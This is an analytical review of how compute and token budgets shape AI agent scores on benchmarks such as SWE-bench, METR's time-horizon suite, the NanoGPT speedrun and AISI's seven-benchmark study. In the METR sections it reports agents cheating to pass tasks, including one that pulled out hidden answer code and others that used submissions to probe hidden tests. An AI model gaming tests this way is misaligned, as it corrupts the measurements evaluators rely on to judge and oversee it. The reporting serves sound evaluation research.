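They attribute the saving to better allocation, since a fixed cap gives easy tasks steps they don't need. This explanation is incomplete, because an agent with a fixed cap can also stop when it has finished, and unused steps cost nothing. The flexible rule can save money only if agents behave differently when they believe fewer steps remain. In one pair of runs, the agent with 64 steps from the start spent over 30 of them on a complicated test script and never produced a fix, while the agent that began with 52 made its changes one class at a time and used the extension to check them. In repeated runs,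 the agent succeeded in four of ten with the flexible rule and two of ten with the fixed cap, so the example illustrates how the saving might arise but doesn't establish it.

A tighter version of the rule, from the 25th percentile to the 50th, matched or beat a fixed cap at the 50th. But Claude solved 11 fewer tasks with it than with no cap, Gemini 8 fewer and GPT-4.1 5 fewer. Guo and colleagues tested the same version on all 500 tasks with two newer models and two scaffolds, Trae Agent (which Gao and Peng also used) and Mini-SWE-Agent. It cut costs by 41.4% on average and lowered the success rate by 10.7 percentage points. The two studies therefore agree fairly well when both use the unlimited agent as the baseline.

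### What failures cost

Fan and colleagues compared five scaffolds with three models each on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Their most quoted case is SWE-agent with GPT-4o-mini, which used more than four times as many tokens when it failed as when it succeeded. They describe agents stuck in repetitive loops and call such runs "expensive failures". Their other pairings vary enormously:

| Scaffold and model | Solved, out of 50 | Tokens per failure | Tokens per success | Ratio |
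|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoCodeRover, GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 328,000 | 25,000 | 13.1 |
| SWE-agent, GPT-4o-mini | 5 | 8,867,000 | 1,865,000 | 4.8 |
| SWE-agent, Qwen3-32B | 14 | 519,000 | 383,000 | 1.4 |
| Agentless, GPT-4o-mini | 13 | 58,000 | 54,000 | 1.1 |
| Agentless-mini, GPT-4o-mini | 10 | 33,500 | 44,000 | 0.8 |

Agentless and Agentless-mini follow a fixed sequence of stages, so the model cannot get stuck repeating steps, and its failures cost about as much as its successes. The large cost gaps between failures and successes come from scaffolds that let the model keep going.

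SWE-agent's ratio of 4.8 rests on only five successes and depends partly on the cost cap. At GPT-4o-mini's price of 15 cents per million input tokens, 8.9 million tokens cost a little more than the $1 cap before any discount for repeated text, so most of the failed runs probably continued until they reached the cap. Fan and colleagues attribute the model's very high number of calls to its low price, which allowed more attempts before the cap. With a $2 cap, runs stuck in a loop would have used about twice as many tokens, and the ratio would have been close to ten without any change in the agent, so such ratios should always be reported with the cap used.

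A cap is the simplest protection against expensive failures, but it may also stop runs that would have succeeded. In this pairing, the average success took about 82 calls and the average failure 192. A cap of 100 calls would have saved a lot of money, but it would also have stopped any success that needed more than 100, and the number of those can't be determined from the averages.

### Stopping runs that look finished or hopeless

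A fixed cap stops every run at the same point. EET, a system by Guo and colleagues, instead tries to detect from a run's state when more work is unlikely to help.

To collect experience, the system first has an agent work through 207 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, another subset of SWE-bench, chosen so that none also appears in SWE-bench Verified. For each success, a model writes a short summary of the problem, the main steps and the reasons for trusting the fix. When the agent faces a new task, the system finds the most similar summary and, if it is similar enough, adds it to the agent's instructions. After each code change or test, the agent rates its confidence that the current fix is sufficient, and it stops if the rating exceeds a threshold. For scaffolds that write several candidate fixes and choose among them, the system also stops producing candidates when confidence in the latest one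 is very high or very low.

Guo and colleagues tested EET with three scaffolds and two models on all 500 tasks. It reduced costs by 19% to 55%, or 32% on average, and the largest drop in success rate across the six combinations was 0.2 percentage points, or one task. EET stopped early on only 11.3% of tasks. In Trae Agent, which writes several candidate solutions, one early stop can save entire further attempts.

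Stopping early produced the saving, and the stored experience kept the agent from stopping too soon. Without that experience, Trae Agent with GPT-5-mini still stopped based on its confidence rating, but it had no earlier case for comparison. Costs fell by 59% instead of 28%, and the success rate dropped by 10.4 points. When Guo and colleagues kept the experience and removed early stopping, the agent cost slightly more than the original and its success rate was 0.4 points higher.

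The low average loss is therefore less general than it sounds. Most of SWE-bench Lite comes from the same dozen Python projects as SWE-bench Verified, so a similar past case is often available. Guo and colleagues also tested 50 tasks from projects absent from the stored experience. Costs fell from $12.70 to $9.60 and the success rate stayed at 14%, but that is only seven solved tasks, too few to detect a modest loss.

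The confidence ratings are useful but imperfect predictors of whether a fix will pass the tests. Fixes rated above 90 passed 64% to 93% of the time, depending on the scaffold and model, while fixes rated below 40 still passed 9% to 14% of the time. A company may accept giving up on a task with a one-in-ten chance of success. This is a bigger problem for an evaluator measuring ability, because these early stops depend on how a run is going, and counting them as failures lowers the score by an unknown amount.

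### Small model first, large model second

Zhou and colleagues' "timeout cascade" starts each task with GLM-4.7-Flash, a model with 30 billion parameters. If that model runs out of time, produces nothing usable or fails the task's tests, GLM-4.7, with 355 billion parameters, starts again from the original code.

On the easy tasks in SWE-bench Verified, which should take a person less than 15 minutes, the small model solved 62% and the large model 77%. On tasks that should take more than an hour, the small model solved 2% and the large model 36%. Easy and medium tasks make up 91% of the benchmark, so there are many opportunities to use the small model instead of the large one.

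Zhou and colleagues calculated the cascade's results from separate runs of the two models on 466 tasks, without running the cascade itself. They tried time limits for the small model between zero and 120 minutes. The 120-minute limit used the fewest GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one graphics processor working for an hour), reducing the total by 16.4%, from 2,585 to 2,160. However, it raised the average time per task from about 42 to 84 minutes.

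The saving came from trying the small model first and checking its work. The cascade's best setting was a limit of 120 minutes, which was already the maximum for every run, so it had no additional time limit. Shorter limits lost some of the saving by stopping runs that would have succeeded. The paper attributes the saving to the small model's tendency to finish the tasks it can solve and use up its time on the rest, but if running time separated the two groups well, a limit shorter than 120 minutes should have been cheaper.

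The cascade also solved 73.4% of tasks, compared with 71.2% for the large model alone. It could not have done worse than the large model, because it keeps the small model's fix only if that fix passes the benchmark's own tests, and otherwise uses the large model's previously recorded result. Any task that either model solved therefore counts as solved. A company doesn't have these tests when a new bug report arrives, because they come from a fix that a human had already written. With weaker tests, the cascade would sometimes accept a wrong fix from the small model and never call the large one. The reported saving is best read as what a cascade can achieve with a perfect verifier, a condition that also matters for repeated short runs.

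### Tasks that no budget can solve

As an agent's budget grows, its measured success rate on SWE-bench can level off below 100% even if it has found a correct solution to every task. When a bug report has several reasonable interpretations and the tests accept only one, a correct solution can be counted as a failure.

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reported that some tasks in the original benchmark were hard or impossible to solve, so scores understated what models could do. Three experts had reviewed each of 1,699 tasks, and OpenAI kept 500 of the better ones. Yang and colleagues had used the full original set, so some of their 691 cut-off runs were probably on tasks that the agent could not have solved even with a larger budget. This makes their conclusion about the $4 cap somewhat more plausible, though because of flaws in the benchmark rather than anything about the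 agent.

The review did not remove all the faults. By 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and in *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, OpenAI examined whether the models or the tasks were responsible for the slow progress. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each of the 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved reliably in 64 separate runs. In at least 59.4% of these tasks, the tests rejected solutions that worked.

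That is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. If correct solutions always failed the tests for these tasks, the highest honest score would be about 84%, only three points above the best result at the time. The real limit is less exact, because an agent may happen to choose the interpretation that the tests require and pass a faulty task. The 362 tasks outside the audit may also contain faults, but o3 solved those reliably, so their tests can't be rejecting many correct solutions.

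With no step limit, Claude 4 Sonnet still failed 25 of Gao and Peng's 100 tasks. If their sample contained faulty tasks at the same rate as the whole benchmark, about 16 of the 100 had tests that could reject a correct solution. These tests may have caused a large share of the 25 failures, and a bigger budget would not have prevented those.

Faulty tests also distort measurements of how many steps and GPU-hours failed runs use. If an agent fixes the bug and submits at step 40 but the tests reject the fix, the run counts as a 40-step failure. In a cascade, when the tests reject the small model's correct fix, the large model then uses more GPU-hours on a task it may be just as unable to pass.

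To learn whether a higher cap would help, evaluators should therefore separate three groups of failures: runs that the cap stopped, runs in which the agent submitted a wrong solution, and runs in which the tests rejected a working one. A larger budget can directly prevent only the first kind. As scores on SWE-bench Verified approach its ceiling, the third group makes up a growing share of the remaining failures, and the benchmark can no longer show much benefit from a larger budget, even if agents would use it well. OpenAI recommended reporting results on SWE-Bench Pro instead, which is one of the benchmarks on which McFadyen and colleagues tested much larger token budgets. Its tests need the same scrutiny before evaluators attribute a plateau in scores to the limits of the agents.

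## METR's evaluations and the comparison with paid human work

Most SWE-bench evaluators chose their caps to save money or time. METR tries to set its token caps high enough that they don't affect the results, then checks whether they did. For the models it tested up to early 2026, these checks suggest that a larger budget would have done little to improve the result of a single run. But when METR later gave agents budgets of thousands of dollars for a research problem and compared them with people, the newer models' results kept improving as they spent more.

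### How METR runs an evaluation

METR first tries a new model on a small development set, where it chooses a scaffold and fixes failures unrelated to the model's ability. It then runs each task in a separate test set six times independently, for about 1,000 runs in all. Each run has a token limit and a time limit. Afterward, METR looks for cheating and checks whether the model had enough tokens. The process takes at least one to two weeks.

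The method comes from Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, who used about eight runs per task. They model the probability that an agent completes a task as

p = σ(β(log h − log t)),

where t is the time the task takes people, h is the agent's 50% time horizon and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The function σ turns any number into a probability and equals 50% at zero, so an agent has an even chance on tasks of length h.

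The formula for a time horizon includes people's working time but no budget for the agent, which METR acknowledges as a limitation. The omission matters little if the agent's success rate levels off at a cost far below a person's wages, because any generous budget then produces the same result. If the agent is still improving when it has spent as much as a person would cost, the horizon depends on when the evaluator stops it. METR therefore checks whether the success rate has leveled off before reporting a horizon.

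The formula also shows how much a cap can distort a horizon. GPT-5's 50% horizon was 137 minutes and its 80% horizon was 26 minutes, which implies a β of about 0.83 with natural logarithms. If a tight cap lowered its success on 137-minute tasks from 50% to 45% and left β unchanged, the measured 50% horizon would fall by about a fifth, to about 108 minutes.

A change of that size is small compared with the uncertainty in any single horizon. In a post on the method's limitations, METR (2026) put the usual error at about a factor of two in each direction, and more for recent models. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Much of this uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks, which affects every measurement on the same suite in the same direction. Comparing two budgets on identical tasks is therefore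 more precise than the intervals suggest, but probably not precise enough to detect a 10% difference.

### People had budgets too

METR paid professionals to attempt its tasks, timed them, and gave them bonuses for succeeding and for finishing faster than others. On the two suites with longer tasks, Kwa and colleagues collected 558 attempts, of which 286 succeeded. They set each task's length to the geometric mean time of its successful attempts, or to a researcher's estimate where there was no usable success.

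Leaving out the failures makes tasks look shorter than they are. If someone works for six hours without finishing, the task probably takes that person more than six hours, just as an agent stopped at its cap needed more than the cap allowed. METR notes that counting the time spent on failed attempts as a minimum would increase the measured task lengths and therefore the agents' horizons. Kwa and colleagues didn't do this because many people failed for reasons that don't apply to a model. Some lacked the right expertise, and the payment scheme gave others an incentive to guess quickly and move on to a task where they could earn more.

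As a check, METR calculated a time horizon for the people themselves. It was about an hour and a half, even though METR paid them for up to eight hours per task. Kwa and colleagues consider this horizon artificially low because of the incentives. The result still shows that "a two-hour task" means one that took two hours when someone succeeded, not one that people reliably finish in two hours.

### Checking for a plateau

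METR checks whether its token budget was large enough by recalculating the time horizon as if the cap had been lower. For each lower cap, it counts every run that had not finished by that point as a failure. If the horizon levels off well before the actual cap, few additional runs succeeded near the end of the budget.

METR evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025 with a budget of 32 million tokens per run, its highest up to then. It needed the larger budget because its scaffold generates several possible actions at each step, and the interface it had to use could return only one answer per request. The model used the tokens productively, but those beyond 5 million had only a modest effect. METR concluded that the models on its chart were unlikely to benefit from higher budgets.

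Other decisions in the same evaluation clearly affected the result. METR found seven tasks with faults, such as unclear instructions, and 14 runs in which the agent had cheated to get a passing score. Its report gives the horizon under several treatments:

| Treatment | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Standard analysis, with cheating counted as failure | 2 h 42 min |
| Seven faulty tasks left out | 3 h 28 min |
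| Cheating counted as success | 3 h 50 min |
| Both changes | 5 h 15 min |

METR checked only failed runs for faulty tasks, so the second and fourth rows are biased upward. Even so, an evaluator who wanted a more accurate horizon would probably have done better to spend money on checking the tasks than on doubling the budget.

Some of the curves jump at the right-hand edge. METR's scaffold reminds an agent to submit when it has nearly run out of tokens, and several models submit their work only then. Such a jump could mean that the agent was still making progress during the flat stretch before it, or only that it delayed submitting a finished solution. The jump is a reason to expect better results from a larger budget only if the agent was still making progress.

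### Opus 4.5 at 32 million tokens

The clearest test of METR's budgets was its February 2026 comparison of scaffolds. METR usually runs models in simple general-purpose scaffolds, and critics suspected that the developers' own products, Claude Code and Codex, would get better results from the models. METR therefore ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex, and compared the results with its earlier ones for the same models. Opus 4.5 had a budget of 8 million tokens per run in either scaffold, and GPT-5 had 16 million.

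Neither Claude Code nor Codex clearly outperformed METR's scaffold. When METR repeatedly resampled its data, Claude Code came out ahead in 50.7% of the samples, about what two equally good scaffolds would give. Codex came out ahead in only 14.5%.

One possible explanation was that the products needed more tokens. Claude Code can start additional agents to search the code or plan the next steps, and the curve for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code had not clearly flattened by 8 million tokens. When METR repeated the measurement with 32 million tokens, the preliminary horizon "barely changed", and METR concluded that the budget was probably not a major factor.

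This rerun is better evidence of the effect of a higher cap than the chart that prompted it. The scaffold told the agent how many tokens it had left, so the agent may have spread its work over its whole budget. An agent that does this submits some of its solutions late under any cap, so its curve is still rising when it reaches the cap. With four times the tokens, it might just submit the same solutions later. METR did not test this explanation, but the result shows that a rising curve from capped runs doesn't guarantee that a higher cap will help.

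METR published no figure for the second horizon, and "barely" could mean a change of about 10%, which would be hard to detect with this measurement. The test, which used only one model in one scaffold, supports METR's choice of budget for Opus 4.5, but it has to be repeated for newer models.

Many runs on METR's tasks also end before any cap applies. Kwa and colleagues read 32 failed runs by OpenAI's o1 and found that the agent had given up too early in 16, for instance by submitting without checking its answer. A larger budget doesn't help an agent that stops early. In 31 failed runs by GPT-4, the most common problem was repeating an action that had already failed. This accounted for 12 of the failures, and more tokens would have allowed more repetitions in those runs.

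### When scoring matters more than the budget

By mid-2026, METR's main difficulty had shifted from the number of tokens to a shortage of tasks in its suite long enough to challenge the newest models. Since May, it has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Cheating makes the problem worse because a single long task can greatly affect the result.

METR (2026) detected cheating more often in its June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol than for any other public model it had run in the same scaffold. In one task the agent extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others it used intermediate submissions to find out what the hidden tests contained. The 50% horizon was about 11.3 hours if METR counted these attempts as failures and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. Discarding the attempts gave 71 hours, but the interval was wide, from 13 to 11,400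 hours, because several of the most informative long tasks then had no data.

METR does not consider any of the three measurements robust. The choice of rule changes the horizon by a factor of more than 20, and no token budget would remove that uncertainty. A larger budget might even increase it, since an agent could use the extra tokens to look for flaws in the test.

### What a longer horizon costs

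A plateau shows how far an agent can get, but not what it costs to get there. METR's total spending doesn't show this either, because METR sometimes continues far into the flat part of a curve to be sure that it has flattened. It may therefore spend barely enough to reach the plateau on one model and many times more than necessary on another.

In December 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord estimated the costs from a chart that METR published with its GPT-5 evaluation. The chart plots each model's time horizon against dollars spent, with a line for human work at about $120 per hour. METR included it partly to show that the evaluation might have stopped GPT-5 before the model's performance levelled off.

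Ord divides the cost of a task by the time it takes a person. If H(x) is the horizon an agent reaches when it spends x dollars, its hourly cost is x/H(x). This cost falls as long as 1% more spending lengthens the horizon by more than 1%. It is lowest where the two percentages are equal, which Ord calls the sweet spot. Beyond it, each further hour of human-equivalent work costs more than the average so far. He places the saturation point where a 10% increase in spending lengthens the horizon by only 1%, a tenth of the proportional gain at the sweet spot. He calls the choice of a tenth somewhat arbitrary.

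Costs at the sweet spots ranged from $0.40 an hour for Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to $40 an hour for OpenAI's o3. Beyond those points, costs rose steeply. Grok 4's reached about $13 an hour at the start of its final plateau, and o3's reached $350 an hour, almost three times the human rate, at its full horizon of an hour and a half.

GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour for 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour for two-hour tasks, or roughly $10 and $240 per task. The cost per task therefore rose about 25-fold, while task length rose less than threefold. Over this range, a tenfold increase in spending about doubled the horizon. On two-hour tasks, GPT-5 cost as much as a person and failed half the time.

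A $10 cap would therefore have cut GPT-5's time horizon from two hours to 45 minutes, though a buyer might still prefer the cap and give the longer tasks to people. Ord worries more that the published trend in time horizons follows the expensive end of these curves. In his sample, models with longer horizons also tended to have higher hourly costs, so part of the trend may reflect rising spending, and the longest horizons may not be economical when a model first reaches them.

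The evidence for that trend is modest. Ord had only a few models and read his values from a published chart. METR estimated its prices for the OpenAI models from an older model, and Ord suspects that the true costs were several times lower. METR's later chart, which uses tokens instead of dollars, shows a smaller gap between OpenAI's models and the others, which fits that suspicion. Late jumps in some curves make it hard to tell where a plateau begins.

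The dollar amounts may also be upper limits. If METR built this chart the same way as its token charts, the horizontal axis shows the most a run could have spent. Runs that finished early would have cost less, so the average cost of a two-hour task would be below $240. None of this changes the shape of GPT-5's curve, since a uniform price cut moves the whole curve left and leaves the 25-fold ratio unchanged.

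### The expenditure horizon

In July 2026, METR proposed the expenditure horizon, which compares agents and people at equal spending. It is the largest x for which s_A(x) ≥ s_H(x), where s_A(x) is the agent's score after spending x dollars and s_H(x) is the person's. Below this budget the agent usually scores higher for the same money, and above it the person does.

The definition of the expenditure horizon assumes that agents make faster progress at first but people keep improving for longer. On RE-Bench, METR's set of long machine-learning research tasks, agents in 2024 outscored human experts when both had two hours, but the experts were ahead when both had eight. If an agent outperforms people at every budget, the curves don't cross, so there is no expenditure horizon.

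The measure suits work with a continuous score. It uses the agent's whole curve, so the evaluator doesn't have to pick a single budget. It also includes the cost of experiments, which in machine-learning research can exceed the cost of the model's tokens.

At the expenditure horizon, a person would have produced the same result for the same money, so using the agent saves the buyer nothing. The saving is greatest at a smaller budget, where one more dollar would improve the result equally whether spent on the agent or on a person. A buyer who can hire both should stop the agent there and pay a person to continue, provided that the agent's work hasn't made the remaining improvements harder to find.

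### Six agents on the NanoGPT speedrun

METR tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed quality as quickly as possible on eight H100 processors. Between May 2024 and April 2026, participants set 82 records and reduced the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes.

To estimate the cost of human progress, METR interviewed two frequent contributors about six of their records. The contributors had spent about 142 hours on improvements that added up to 9.8%, or about 14 hours per 1%. METR also asked a language model to estimate the work behind every record, then scaled its estimates up because they were too low compared with the interviews. The scaled estimates gave about 16 hours per 1%. At $150 an hour, METR rounded the cost to $2,500 per 1% improvement.

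The estimate probably understates the human work because it leaves out earlier research used in some records. One contributor also reported about 500 further hours of thinking and discussion over the year. That is about 28 hours for each of the contributor's 18 records, more than the average of 24 hours that METR counted per record.

METR then started six agents from record 78, set in March 2026, when training took about 86 seconds. Each run could cost up to $10,000 over five days and had access to 32 processors. Experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost in most runs. The scaffold prompted agents to continue until they reached a large token limit, because they often declared themselves finished before trying very hard.

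The agents' own measurements overstated their progress, because training times vary between runs and the agents' curves recorded the best score so far. If an agent tests ten equally fast versions, the luckiest will look about 1.5 standard deviations better than average. With 650 versions, about as many as GPT-5.5 produced, the luckiest will look more than three standard deviations better. A curve of best scores can therefore rise with the budget even if the agent's versions get no faster.

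METR reran every solution that claimed progress at least 40 times. The gains by GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared, so their expenditure horizons were zero. The other four agents had horizons between $600 and $3,300. Opus 4.8 made training about 1.5% faster and GPT-5.5 about 1%, equivalent to one or two human contributions.

The contest's maintainer judged that about 70% of the two agents' ideas could be merged into the project, and these accounted for roughly 50% to 60% of the speedup. He praised GPT-5.5's redesign of how training data is loaded, but described most of the changes as "fiddling with knobs". Some would have been useless outside the contest, such as freezing part of the model just before it reached the target.

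These results suggest that testing with a low spending cap underestimates newer models more than older ones. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 levelled off early, so a budget of a few hundred dollars would have been enough to measure their full ability. GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 kept improving into the thousands of dollars, gaining roughly the same amount each time spending doubled. People's gains were closer to a fixed amount per dollar, which is why they eventually overtook the agents. Each model had only one reported run, so the exact shape of any one curve is uncertain.

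### How much the human price matters

The dollar value of an expenditure horizon depends heavily on the estimate of human cost. METR recalculated it for the two best agents:

| Assumed human cost of a 1% improvement | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

Lowering the human cost by a factor of 2.5 reduces Opus 4.8's horizon by a factor of more than 27 and puts GPT-5.5 ahead. The agents' gains came in steps, and when human labour is cheaper, the agent and human lines last cross at a small early gain instead of a larger, later one. At the highest human cost, Opus 4.8's horizon is above the $10,000 that METR says it spent on any one run. That horizon seems to assume that the agent would have kept its gain, but not added to it, if METR had spent more.

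The size of the improvement is more informative than the crossing point. A 1.5% gain is small in a contest where people achieved a 33-fold speedup, whatever an hour of their time costs. METR also thinks a more efficient scaffold would lower the agents' costs without greatly changing the largest speedup the agents found.

Starting from record 78 may have made the agents look worse, because it already included some improvements found by AI, so some of the easy work had already been done. METR had earlier tried starting from record 12, but the models seemed to remember later records from their training, which would have made them look much better than they were.

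Newer models may do better. The Decoder noted in *METR introduces a new metric …* (2026) that the test did not include Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Opus 5. Anthropic claims that Opus 5 reaches similar performance with 26% fewer computing steps on average. By METR's reasoning, that saving alone would change little, especially since most of the money went on experiments. A new model would have to find improvements that the older ones missed no matter how much was spent.

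### The case that agents get too little labour

Joel Becker of METR and a co-author argue in *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher If You Let The AIs Use Adequate Labor* (2026) that ordinary benchmarks stop agents far too soon. They define adequate labour as enough tokens for performance to level off or, for readers who care about cost, more money than it would cost to have a person do the same task.

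The argument draws on METR's experience with RE-Bench. When METR first tested agents on it, the team thought that models such as o1-preview were far too weak for the tasks and that their scores would soon stop rising. The scores showed a hint of levelling off between 12 and 20 attempts per task, but with more data they continued to rise.

Becker and his co-author think three other benchmarks have the same problem, including WeirdML and PaperBench. In WeirdML, a set of 19 unusual machine-learning problems, an agent spends at most a few dollars per run on work that might cost hundreds of dollars if a person did it. In PaperBench, where agents try to reproduce published research, human experts scored about twice as high as the best agent but had four times as long. The models of early 2025 levelled off after a few hours, so the shorter limit was reasonable then, but Becker and his co-author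 expect models from April 2026 to make better use of the time.

PostTrainBench gives an agent ten hours on one processor to improve a language model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and several of OpenAI's Codex models stopped after two to four hours on average, so raising the limit to 20 hours would probably change nothing for them. To use more of the time, they would need a scaffold that keeps them working, like the one METR used for NanoGPT. Longer runs tended to score higher, but this doesn't show that the extra time caused the gain, because an agent may continue for longer when its approach is going well.

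The examples from these three benchmarks are predictions, since Becker and his co-author did not rerun any of them with a larger budget. Far less money was spent on agents than on people, but some agents in METR's NanoGPT runs gained nothing from thousands of dollars. How much a benchmark understates an agent's ability therefore has to be measured for each agent and type of task. Becker and his co-author say the limits of spending more tokens are still unclear, but they expect the largest gains on software projects that divide into parts and on machine-learning experiments where an agent can try many cheap options.

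They also concede in a footnote that performance within a single attempt typically levels off over time. The steady rise on RE-Bench came from making more attempts and keeping the best one. A scaffold can combine such attempts into what looks like one long run, because RE-Bench usually lets the agent see its score as it works.

With this concession, the argument is largely consistent with METR's budget checks. Opus 4.5's result barely changed at 32 million tokens in a scaffold that made one attempt at a time. The same tokens might have achieved more if split across several fresh attempts, provided the agent could recognise the best one. A plateau in METR's charts therefore depends on both the model and how the scaffold uses the budget, so it can't establish the most the model could achieve with the same money.

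## Seven benchmarks run with much larger token budgets

METR's checks on its token budgets covered one suite of tasks and usually one model at a time. In June 2026 AISI published a much broader test, in which McFadyen and colleagues gave agents between 5 and 100 million tokens per run on seven benchmarks. On average, the larger budgets added almost 12 percentage points on two of the benchmarks and about 0.3 points on two others. The difference comes partly from the tasks and partly from the budgets evaluators usually allow, which are already large on some benchmarks and small on others.

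### How AISI ran the study

In the main experiment, six models attempted five benchmarks. The models were Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6 and GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4, released between May 2025 and March 2026. All six had the same scaffold, prompts and budgets, so the setup is unlikely to explain differences between older and newer models.

Three of the five benchmarks give the agent tools and a working environment that keeps its state between steps. Terminal-Bench 2.0 and SWE-Bench Pro test software work, and FrontierMath consists of very hard mathematics problems whose answers the agent submits as a short Python function. The other two are sets of questions the agent answers without tools. Humanity's Last Exam covers expert knowledge in many academic fields. In HealthBench, the agent replies to medical conversations, and a language model grades the replies against criteria that physicians wrote.

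The scaffold was a simple loop with compaction, designed to keep the agent working. After each submission, it prompted the agent to refine its answer or try a different approach. In half the runs, the agent learned only that its answer had been saved. In the other half, it learned whether the answer was correct (or, on HealthBench, how many points it had earned), and the run ended at the first fully correct answer. With five runs per task in each condition, the main experiment had nearly 24,000 runs. Many used only part of their budget because the scaffold also ended a run when the agent kept submitting the same answer.

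McFadyen and colleagues reused earlier AISI evaluations for the two cybersecurity benchmarks. Those evaluations had a similar setup, and agents always learned whether they had succeeded. Ten models had attempted 71 capture-the-flag tasks with up to 50 million tokens per run. Each task hides a piece of text in a deliberately vulnerable system. Five models had attempted The Last Ones, a long simulated attack on a company network, with up to 100 million tokens per run. The study includes twelve models, but no benchmark has results for all of them.

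### Gains from the usual budget to the cap

McFadyen and colleagues compared success at their own cap with success at the budget that published evaluations usually allow. They converted step and time limits into tokens, and where the usual budgets covered a range, they used the top of it as the baseline. To make the rows easier to compare, the last column below divides each gain by the logarithm of the factor by which the budget grew.

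| Benchmark | Tasks | Usual budget, tokens | AISI's cap, tokens | Average gain, points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | +11.9 | 6.3 |
| FrontierMath | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | +11.7 | 11.7 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 86 | 7.3 million | 10 million | +1.3 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 100 | 16 million | 30 million | +0.3 | 1.0 |
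| HealthBench | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | +0.3 | 0.1 |

The gain of +1.3 on Terminal-Bench came with a budget increase of only 37%. Relative to that increase, scores rose about as steeply as on FrontierMath. The figure of 9.2 is rough because it scales up a small change, but it is a reason not to conclude that agents had run out of useful things to do.

SWE-Bench Pro looks much closer to a real plateau, because success rates barely rose when the token budget nearly doubled. This fits METR's finding that Claude Opus 4.5 gained little on software tasks when its budget rose from 8 to 32 million tokens.

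The FrontierMath result comes from only 12 problems, so the 11.7-point gain is equivalent to solving about 1.4 more of them, and one or two problems could account for most of it. The gains also varied between models, with a reported spread of ±11.0 points.

On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 15.5 points when agents learned whether each answer was correct and 8.3 points when they didn't. An agent that can submit hundreds of answers might succeed by guessing or because the grader is lenient. AISI removed the multiple-choice questions to make guessing harder and compared the grader, GPT-4o-mini, with two stronger models on a sample of submissions. GPT-4o-mini accepted only 1 of 2,186 wrong answers but rejected 22 of 184 correct ones. Lenient grading therefore explains very little of the gain, and the scores are probably slightly too low.

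The published limits of 64,000 tokens for Humanity's Last Exam and 16,000 for HealthBench applied to output, but AISI's curves also count the tokens the model reads. AISI's starting budgets are therefore somewhat tighter than the published limits, which could make the gains from larger budgets look slightly bigger than they are.

HealthBench has the smallest usual budget in the table, yet increasing it more than 600-fold barely raised the score. The agent may lack the medical knowledge it needs, and it has no tool to check its reply. The grading is noisy, but AISI keeps the best score from each run, so noise would tend to raise the score as the agent makes more submissions. The lack of a gain is therefore fairly convincing for this scaffold.

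### Why AISI also reports a 25% gain on software tasks

AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a summary of the same research for a wider audience, reports that raising the budget from 1 to 10 million tokens improved performance by about 25% on Terminal-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro. This seems to contradict the table, which shows gains of 1.3 and 0.3 points.

The two sets of figures cover different parts of the same curves. For SWE-Bench Pro, the table starts at 16 million tokens, above where the 25% comparison ends. For Terminal-Bench, the ranges overlap only between 7.3 and 10 million. Agents improved a great deal between 1 million tokens and the top of the usual range, but much less between there and AISI's cap.

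The 25% is probably also a relative increase. The summary gives a similar figure, about 22%, for mathematics and academic questions. That can't be an average gain in percentage points, because neither benchmark gained more than 12 points on average over the full range in the table. On FrontierMath, the average success rate rose 11.7 points to 62.5%, a relative increase of 23%. Agents solved about two thirds of the tasks on both software benchmarks at their caps. If they solved about as many at 10 million tokens, a relative increase of 25% means they solved roughly 53% at 1 million, so the larger budget added about 13 points.

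Evaluators therefore need to know where their own budget falls in the usual range. The 7.3 million tokens for Terminal-Bench correspond to a time limit of 3.3 hours, the longest of any task in the benchmark, while the median task allows 15 minutes. On SWE-Bench Pro, the table's gain of 0.3 points is for evaluators who already allow 250 steps. A limit of 50 steps stops agents at about half a million tokens and probably loses more than the 13 points.

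### Curves that were still rising at the cap

McFadyen and colleagues used the 1-point convention for the slope at the cap to separate the curves that had nearly flattened from those that were still rising.

| Benchmark | Cap, tokens | Models still rising at the cap |
|---|---|---|
| Capture-the-flag tasks | 50 million | All 10 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 10 million | All 6 |
| The Last Ones | 100 million | 3 of 5 |
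| FrontierMath | 10 million | Most of the newer models, but neither of the two oldest |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 30 million | 3 of 6 with feedback, 3 of 6 without |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 5 million | 2 of 6 with feedback, 1 of 6 without |
| HealthBench | 10 million | None of 6 |

The results are clearest for the capture-the-flag tasks and Terminal-Bench, because every model shows the same pattern. Even the largest budgets tested were too small for these models to reach their highest possible scores in this scaffold.

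The result for SWE-Bench Pro is much harder to interpret. Scores for GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 were still rising both with and without feedback, while Opus 4.5's were still rising only without it and Opus 4.6's only with it. There is no obvious reason for feedback to have opposite effects on the two Opus models. With 500 runs per curve, two late successes are enough to cross the 1-point line, so the pattern may be mostly chance. The average gain of 0.3 points is the more useful result.

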